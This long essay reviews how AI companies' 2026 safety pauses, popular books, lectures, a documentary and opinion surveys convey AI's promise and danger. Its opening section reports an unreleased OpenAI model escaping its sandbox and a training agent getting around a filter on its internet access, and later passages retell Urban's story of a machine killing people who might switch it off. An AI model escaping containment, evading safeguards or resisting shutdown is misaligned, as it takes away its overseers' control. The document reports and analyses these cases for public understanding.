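An action is better evidence of sincerity than an essay when the action requires a sacrifice, outsiders can check it, and self-interest would have led to a different choice. None of the companies' main decisions in 2026 meets all three conditions.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits Amodei's stated beliefs, since a careful company that stops alone would hand the lead to others. A month earlier he had written that rules Anthropic drew up in advance often turned out to be too rigid. But a company that cared only about revenue would have made the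 same change, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. It does show how weak a voluntary pledge is, because Anthropic could withdraw it just as competition was making it harder to keep.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, suggests that the slowdown was expensive. The new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the model activity it monitored. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3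 billion, and investors were unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

Liu also reports that some commentators suspected OpenAI's pause was marketing, and others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a respectable way to describe a training run that was going badly. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether these suspicions were right. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it, too, had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

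OpenAI went further in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told his staff he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival companies. Later that month, an agent in training got around a filter that restricted its internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". But Siddiqui notes that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position loses less by pausing, because it can use the idle chips to serve existing customers. Shelving a finished model is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

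On 30 November, eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

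Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" for an industry in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because most of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and much of its progress comes from that research. He expects the less conspicuous 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Both estimates come from a model with very uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that the amount of publicity a measure gets is a poor guide to its effect.

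ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the rise may have had other causes. Still, it makes it harder to cite the delay as proof of sacrifice, because the company's owners seem to have lost nothing by it.

A few weeks earlier, the testing organisation METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, so outsiders now had better evidence that the company was speeding up while its chief executive called for slower progress. OpenAI similarly published a measure of how well its models predict text before further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz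 quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". These disclosures are somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the pauses, because they help rivals or critics and cannot be taken back, although they also advertise the companies' rapid progress.

Amodei promised in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The old pledge at least referred to safeguards that outsiders could try to verify were in place. The new one depends on the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders, who would have to reach that conclusion while running one of the most valuable companies in the world. Amodei writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. The law he proposes would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model,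 including one of Anthropic's, whatever the company believed.

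## Books, talks, films and press coverage for general readers

People outside the field are more likely to hear about AI's promise and danger from a blog, a radio lecture, a popular book or a film than from Amodei's essays or Jones's model. They already know intelligent machines from fiction.

### Hopes and fears in fiction

Two Cambridge researchers surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) and found four main hopes, each with a matching fear. The table uses their terms for these hopes and fears, and its examples come from well-known stories.

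| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Immortality:** much longer lives | **Inhumanity:** losing one's identity | In L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900), a tinsmith replaces a woodman's body piece by piece. An axe can no longer hurt him, but he stops loving the woman he meant to marry. |
| **Ease:** a life free of work | **Obsolescence:** becoming redundant | In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), machines do most of the work, and the people they replaced feel useless. |
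| **Gratification:** machines that fulfil one's desires | **Alienation:** people no longer need each other | In Isaac Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), robots serve people so well that they can hardly bear to be in the same room as one another. |
| **Dominance:** power over others | **Uprising:** machines turn against people | In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), governments use robots as soldiers, and the robots later rebel and wipe out humanity. |

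Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its corresponding fear. For example, a ruler with a robot army is powerful only while the robots obey. Dihal has also argued in a lecture that people give imagined machines humanlike qualities so that the machines can fulfil human hopes, but that these qualities would also let the machines refuse.

Russell's argument about objectives reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that machines have a humanlike will to rebel. Someone who knows the danger only from *R.U.R.* may look for resentment in a machine and feel safe if they find none.

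### Tim Urban's essay

Tim Urban published the first part of *The AI Revolution* on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015 and the second part later that month. He begins with the speed of progress, joking that a Stone Age time traveller would have had to go forward more than 100,000 years to die of shock at what he saw, but that after the invention of farming, 12,000 years would have been enough.

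In the second part, Urban first asks readers to set their scepticism aside while he describes the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to help people conquer disease, ageing and finally death. Urban had expected Kurzweil's critics to call this impossible. Instead, many told him that it could all happen if people reached superintelligence safely, "but that's the hard part". Urban then turns from the hope to the danger.

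His main image for this combination of hope and worry is a balance beam, which he takes from Bostrom. Every species wobbles along the beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other. Almost all so far have fallen off on the side of extinction, and he thinks superintelligence will probably knock humanity off one side or the other. The image shows how one invention could justify both great hope and great fear, but it leaves out the outcomes in between, such as a future in which people survive with no say over what happens to them.

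Urban explains the danger with a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to handwrite "We love our customers" on cards. Turry becomes superintelligent and kills everyone, because people might switch it off and it can use their atoms. It then covers the Earth with stacks of cards. Urban stresses that Turry never turns evil and is as indifferent to people as they are to the hair they cut off.

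The story conveys Russell's argument about objectives well, but it suggests that AI systems usually have one simple goal that a programmer wrote down. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, pointed out that most AI programs then had no overall goal. Apple's Siri, for example, seemed to follow a long list of rules. Muehlhauser worked at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) and agreed with most of the essay. Today's language models do not fit the story well either, since they learn from human writing and pick up many human habits.

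Urban tells readers that no one can know what a superintelligence will do, and later that almost any AI will be deadly unless its makers design it with great care. The two claims are compatible, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Still, a reader who remembers only the first claim will think Urban is much less sure of the danger than he is.

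Muehlhauser also cites a survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2013. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome from human-level AI, 17% to a neutral one and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one. The 31% includes outcomes that are merely bad, so it is not a probability of extinction. Muehlhauser adds that many of the respondents were not AI scientists.

An average can also hide a sharp division. If 40 of 100 people gave a bad outcome a 70% chance and the other 60 gave it 5%, the average would be 31%, though nobody gave an answer near that. Muehlhauser thought the worried experts were often much more pessimistic than Urban implied. Many of them were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He also knew a researcher who gave really good outcomes about a 65% chance and extinction about 35%. The researcher was a clear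 net optimist and wanted society to pay hundreds of scientists to work on the problem.

Muehlhauser also corrected Urban's account of the hope, which had made conditional optimism look more widespread among experts than it was. The critics who accepted Kurzweil's vision in principle were often futurists themselves, like Bostrom, and Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would say that it "can't happen".

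Near the end, Urban wants humanity to take as long as it needs, but then he thinks about not dying and wonders whether so much caution is necessary. He writes that it would be a "massive bummer" if people cured death right after he died. He admits that this is selfish, and in a few lines he explains the conflict between present and future people that Bostrom later put into formulas. He asks readers to think and talk about the subject more and to put more effort into it, but names no particular action.

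In *Wait But Why*, a post on the Future of Life Institute's website, Guan (2015) recommended Urban's AI essay as "equal parts exciting and sobering" and a perfect primer for the layperson. Y Combinator (2018) reported that Urban's posts on AI, Elon Musk and the search for aliens had been read millions of times, but gave no separate figure for the AI essay.

### Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures

In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The BBC broadcast the first of his four lectures on 1 December (BBC, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, 2021) and the last on 22 December.

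Russell expressed both hope and danger when he repeated his claim that success in AI would be humanity's biggest event and perhaps its last. The Reith Lectures' *The Biggest Event in Human History* also credits this line to Stephen Hawking. Russell then described a possible "Golden Age" in which AI gives everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. After discussing the danger in lectures that covered war and work, he ended with a possible way to make AI safe, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want.

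*Guilty* (Tomorrow's Company, 2021) recounts how he explained the danger with two old stories. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he cannot eat or drink. The sorcerer's apprentice tells brooms to fetch water but sets no limit, and nearly drowns. Readers can follow both stories without knowing anything about computers, and the harm in both happens without hatred.

Russell thinks no wording of a wish could be complete, but a listener might conclude that Midas only needed to word his more carefully. The stories also end better than the outcome Russell fears. In the usual versions, a god lets Midas wash the gift away and the sorcerer comes home to stop the brooms, whereas nobody could rescue people who had lost control of a superintelligence.

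Russell used another comparison to argue against an international race. According to the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, he said that fighting over general-purpose AI is as futile as arguing over who has more digital copies of a newspaper. The comparison fits many of AI's benefits, since one country can use a cure for a disease without leaving less of it for others. It is less convincing while the chips that run AI are scarce, or if being first would let a country disarm its rivals.

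Russell asks what will happen if the field achieves its aim. His argument does not depend on a probability of disaster, and the BBC's descriptions of the lectures do not include one. According to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary in a socialist magazine, he said in the first lecture that it was silly to blame companies for maximising profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

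Listeners took different points from the lectures. Tomorrow's Company concluded that the real threat came from businesses with narrow aims, not from AI. The Day's *The most profound change in human history*, written for schools, called the first lecture an "explosive warning", which conveys the danger but not the Golden Age.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. They first argue that superintelligence would be deadly, then tell a story of how it might kill everyone, and end with what people would have to do to survive. The hope they offer is mainly that humanity can still stop developing it.

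Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb". The comparison shows why nobody would win the race to build it, since whoever sets off the bomb dies too. But because suicide bombers want to kill, it could also lead readers to think that the danger lies in the AI companies' intentions, when the companies hope to cure diseases and make money.

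The book's most important comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a trained AI system may similarly end up pursuing goals its developers never intended. The comparison is useful because it explains how training can go wrong even if nobody specifies the goal incorrectly. It is weaker as a forecast because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine their results and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers understand far too little of what they find and will get no second try with a superintelligence.

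They write, without giving a percentage, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. They argue that they can be sure of this without knowing how it would happen, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without following each molecule. But people are sure about the ice because they have seen ice melt many times. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so confidence about AI has to come from the argument.

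Reviewers focused on this certainty. Kraus (2025) objected to it in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that do not quite make sense and premises that are not fully explained. According to the Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Publishers Weekly* called the book a warning "that deserves to be reckoned with" but noted that it includes very few opposing views. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said these questions of style matter less than whether the book's claim is true.

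Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares were so blunt. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about how to talk about the danger. One side believes that moderate language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI, where Soares is president, believes the public is tired of cautious phrases and might act if someone stated the case plainly. Alexander observes that each side's honest opinion matches what it thinks is better publicity.

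The book is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky had sounded before. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment. Three years later he told the public that humanity could survive by demanding an immediate halt.

### *The AI Doc*

The Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher made *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. It played at the Sundance festival in January 2026, where Murray (2026) called it timely, urgent and funny. It reached cinemas that spring. Roher was about to become a father, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he would not, Dario Amodei advises people to do what they would have done anyway, and the optimists say there has never been a better time.

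Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* describes the film's structure. The worried speakers come first, and Roher is so frightened that he asks whether he can find a way to be optimistic. The optimists then reassure him. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender then discuss AI's present harms. Next, the film covers the race between companies and interviews Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Roher stages a false happy ending with babies before the real ending, where he asks viewers to contact Congress and support an international treaty.

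Because the hopeful part follows the frightening one, viewers experience the hope mainly as relief. Mowshowitz admires Roher's openness about this and says the second part is a search for calm rather than truth. The order also separates hope from worry, though many researchers feel both. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, appears among the optimists and talks mostly about benefits, while her brother Dario appears later and talks about needing government help with safety. The worried speakers readily agree that the benefits could be great, so the two groups differ less than their separate scenes suggest.

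The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish explains why an indifferent AI could kill people by comparing humans to ants on the route of a new highway. The comparison quickly conveys danger without malice. But road builders do not need ants, whereas an AI system would at first depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips. One of Mowshowitz's readers also objected that people create nature reserves for animals they could easily destroy.

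Near the end, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, describes a narrow path between letting everyone build AI freely and shutting it down. The metaphor gives viewers a memorable way to combine hope with worry, but it also makes the middle course look wise before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares think only a halt is safe, and the metaphor is not evidence that they are wrong.

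Roher said in Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026) that an "apocaloptimist" refuses to choose between AI ending the world and saving it, and accepts awe and anxiety together. The word describes an attitude rather than a forecast, so people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50% could both adopt it. That makes it easy to share, but a viewer who adopts it still has to decide how likely disaster is and how much risk the benefits would justify.

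People on opposite sides of the AI debate liked the film. Mowshowitz lists praise from Rob Bensinger of MIRI and from the blogger known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. But Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the film as having more anxiety than technological rigour, and FilmSpeak's *The AI Doc* says it does not go deep enough. Mowshowitz, who liked it very much, concedes that Roher did not press the chief executives with hard questions.

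The strongest criticism concerns the optimists, who say little more than that technology has helped people before and will do so again. The writer Aella left the film angry that they had made no real argument. Mowshowitz replies that showing this fairly is informative, because viewers can see that there is no good case for being unworried. He goes too far, because viewers cannot judge arguments that the film leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson noted that better arguments exist and that nobody in the film made them. One is Narayanan and Kapoor's point that businesses test new systems on small jobs before trusting them.

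### What journalists do with a two-part message

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio wrote that August that he had never said he felt lost, to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on doing something useful. He meant that he was reconsidering whether the direction of his research matched his values.

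Bengio and the BBC disagree about whether he used the word, but the headline would mislead even if he had. He had not given up on AI and wanted major changes so that people could "reap the benefits of AI and avoid catastrophic outcomes". Someone who read only the headline would learn that a famous scientist regretted his past, but not that he still had hopes for AI.

Coverage of *The AI Doc* has milder versions of the same problem. Toronto Life introduced its interview with Roher by listing the film's dark subjects and adding, "Somehow, he's still optimistic", as though his optimism needed explaining. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* presented a choice between doom and salvation before adding, "Or both?" Although Roher's film is about refusing to take sides, Improve the News' *The AI Doc* divided opinion about it into two opposing narratives,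 that it is a vital call to action or that it is shallow.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied how *The New York Times* covered AI from 1986 to 2016. They extracted paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each one was. The workers also marked specific hopes, such as better healthcare, and fears, such as losing control of AI.

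Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout, by roughly two or three to one. Fear of losing control of AI and hopes for its use in healthcare both became much more common in the later years. Fast and Horvitz could detect both increases because they recorded hopes and fears separately. If they had used only the scale from pessimistic to optimistic, a paragraph with both a promise to cure cancer and a warning of extinction might have scored as neutral, the same as one with no opinion.

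Their results come from individual paragraphs in one American newspaper, so an article that praised AI at the top and warned about it at the bottom would count as two separate messages. The results also end more than six years before ChatGPT was released. For most of the period they cover, AI was a subject for the science and business pages, and few reporters had reason to ask researchers whether they regretted their work.

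## Opinion surveys and experiments with non-specialists

People outside the field are much less optimistic about AI than those who study it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 experts who had published on AI. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. In Loakman and Lin's own 2025 survey, 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of the next ten years.

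In both surveys, the professionals were a little over three times as likely as the public to be hopeful. The two surveys reached very different people, so the lower figures in the second are not evidence that optimism fell within a year. Loakman and Lin recruited their respondents through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and Reddit. After removing unsuitable answers, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, so 33% of practitioners is 25 people.

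Fifty-one percent of those practitioners expected AI's effect on society to be negative in the future, up from the 46% who thought it was already negative. Yet the average score was very slightly higher for the future than for the present, so others must have expected things to improve. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of the pessimists stay in the field to steer it towards useful ends, which is close to the reason Neel Nanda gave for staying at Google DeepMind.

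### Questions that hide mixed views

Pew also regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Someone who is very excited about AI but slightly more concerned will choose "more concerned", and so will someone who sees nothing good in it. "Equally both" is also ambiguous, because it suits people who feel strong excitement and strong concern as well as people who hardly care.

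Other surveys have the same problem. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk".

Pollsters can avoid this by asking about hope and worry separately. Ipsos, an international polling firm, asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products and services make them excited and, in another question, whether they make them nervous. In recent years about half have agreed with each statement. These totals don't show how many people feel both, because the excited half and the nervous half could be mostly the same people or mostly different ones. Counting the people who feel both requires comparing each person's two answers, as AI Impacts did when it counted the net optimists who also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

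*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, uses four questions about AI's benefits and a separate set about its risks, because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". A respondent can agree with the benefit question that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats and also with the risk question that unchecked AI could be such a threat.

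### How perceived risk and benefit combine

Philipp Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany studied how people combine their separate views of AI's risks and benefits into an overall opinion. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall.

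For Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population gave their ratings. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, then compared the same 1,100 people with 119 academic AI experts. The first four rows below are average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100:

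| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely within ten years** | +25 | +13 |
| **Risk** | +19 | +35 |
| **Benefit** | +15 | −5 |
| **Overall value** | −4 | −20 |
| **Correlation between perceived risk and benefit** | −0.30 | −0.64 |

The experts on average rated these developments as both useful and risky. The correlations in the last row are more informative about mixed views. A correlation of −1 would mean that the people who saw the most risk always saw the least benefit, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two opinions were unrelated. Differences in perceived risk account for about 41% of the differences in perceived benefit among the public, but only about 9% among the experts. Germans outside the field therefore tended to be generally for or against AI, while an expert who saw great benefits could more easily see great risks too.

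Researchers have found the same inverse relation between risk and benefit for many other technologies. People may start from a general liking or dislike of something and then judge its risks and benefits to match. Brauner's surveys cannot show whether this happens with AI, because participants gave all their ratings at the same time.

The 2025 study also gives a formula for each group's overall judgement, on the same scale:

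- Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit.
- Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit.

Benefits count about three times as much as risks in experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's. If perceived risk rises by 50 points and perceived benefit stays the same, the formula gives an overall judgement that is 18 points lower for a member of the public and 10 points lower for an expert.

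The experts liked AI more than the public did because the two groups perceived different amounts of risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that experts discount risk more heavily, but this does not explain the gap. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's formula gives a result of about zero, slightly higher than the −4 the experts actually gave.

Whether people wanted a development had almost no connection with how likely they thought it was. The public gave "AI is misused by criminals" +68 for likelihood and −66 for overall value, and rated AI that improves people's health as the most positive development on the list. Compared with the experts, the public thought it more likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, and had lower expectations for health.

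The expert sample is a weakness because the team recruited it partly through its own contacts, 77 of the 119 experts worked in Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The ratings also cover both everyday and extreme developments, so an expert who is hopeful about medical diagnosis and worried about warfare may not have mixed feelings about superintelligence.

### Headlines about catastrophe and present harms

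Alex Reisner and Zeynep Tufekci complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI causes now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers.

Three online experiments in 2024 involved 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a welcome result. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they all sounded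 alike.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses:

| Rating | February | May | June |
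|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability of causing a catastrophe (1 to 5)** | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| **AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5)** | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| **Impact of present harms (1 to 10)** | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| **Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10)** | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe (in February, by about 7% of the length of the scale). They did not consistently make present harms seem less serious, and in February they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms.

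The −0.42 effect in the May experiment is the only sign of the distraction that critics fear, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's article is much less informative about hope. Its text gives no estimate of how the benefit headlines changed participants' ratings, because its subject is distraction. In June, participants rated AI's benefits and its present harms as similarly likely, and both as clearly more likely than a catastrophe. They thought all three would have about the same impact if they occurred. This is strange if they took "catastrophe" to include human extinction, since losing a job is not nearly as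 bad as everyone dying. Some may have imagined something milder, or given a high number to anything that sounded serious.

Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiments support this for readers, who seem able to start worrying about one risk without worrying less about another. The experiments do not address Reisner's complaint about how conferences spend their time. Participants answered right after reading five headlines, so the experiments cannot show the effect of years of alarming coverage.

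### Talks and longer texts

Some earlier tests had suggested that media coverage can make people think of AI as an extinction risk. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants to raise awareness of such risks, showed articles and videos to Americans and Dutch people. It asked them before and afterwards which events might cause human extinction, and more of them named AI the second time. People who have just watched a video about AI are likely to have it on their minds, so the coverage may have changed what they were thinking about more than what they believed.

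*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a more recent test with a longer message. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 gave matching answers before and after the event on the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

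The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That looks like a jump of 20 percentage points, but the average rose by only about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. The less familiar people were with the arguments, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
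|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A little** | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| **Moderate** | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| **A great deal** | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| **Expert, by their own description** | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments well did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers. If the arguments persuade people when they first hear them, and had already persuaded this group, its estimates should have been higher. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or perhaps newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are already unusually worried. The numbers are also tiny, since 60% of the newcomers is nine people and the fall among experts comes from two.

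The event had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if the same people had heard a talk on something else or by a critic of the book. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, though they answered anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer both. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk.

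The survey had no questions about benefits. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so an estimate of 70% is a forecast of what would happen if little were done to restrain them. An attendee could have given that estimate and still had high hopes for AI that was better managed.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test, although its main question was whether it matters if a text says that a model "thinks" or only that it "processes". American volunteers answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. The choice between human and mechanical words made little or no difference. To check that any text could change opinions in one sitting, the team gave another group alarming articles, including excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks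 and a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.

After reading the alarming articles, the 97 people who passed a comprehension test rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Both ratings rose slightly among people who read the neutral articles, so the difference between the two groups' changes is about half a point. This effect is larger than the one Hoes and Gilardi found, as one would expect from reading eight pages instead of five headlines, but the two studies used different questions.

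Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points after the alarming articles and by between 0.29 and 0.75 points after the neutral ones. Hou and colleagues used more extreme statements after the articles than before, such as the claim that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off, which may explain why agreement fell even after the alarming articles. Because it fell less than after the neutral ones, the alarming articles may have made people more afraid of losing control, but the study did not measure this well.

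The question about AI's effect on society also uses a single scale from positive to negative. Readers who gave a lower answer may have lost some hope, or they may have kept all of it and developed a new fear.

### Whether extinction messages lead to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. In a test of messages with 1,063 people, the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least.

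Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But agreeing with a poll statement takes little effort, and voters who agree may not think about AI again.

The claim about mobilisation is harder to establish than the claim about which message people prefer. Someone who tells a researcher she would act to protect her child's future may not go to a meeting or write to a politician. Public campaigns about extinction from AI were only a few years old in 2025, so their modest results may reflect money and organisation as much as the message. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the paper, says that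 concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. This finding is good evidence about concern but only indirect evidence about action.

People mobilised by worry about their jobs may want retraining, higher unemployment benefits or a tax on automation, none of which would make a superintelligence easier to control. A campaign about jobs could therefore attract far more supporters than a campaign about extinction and still do less to prevent extinction. But it could help indirectly, if politicians who begin by regulating AI in workplaces become more willing to regulate its development.

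### Fear with a remedy

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a dissertation experiment that compared different ways of describing the danger. About 1,200 Americans took part. Some read an article only about the risks from AI, some read one about promising efforts to reduce those risks, and others read a mixed version that began with fear and ended with hope. A control group read none of these.

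All three articles made the risk seem greater, and the purely frightening one had the largest effect. All three also increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful article increased it most, apparently because its readers became more confident that regulation could work. The frightening article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

Research on other subjects has had similar results. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) combined the results of many earlier experiments, mostly about health. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could act effectively against the threat. Otherwise, people were more likely to defend themselves against the fear, such as by denying the danger or refusing to think about it.

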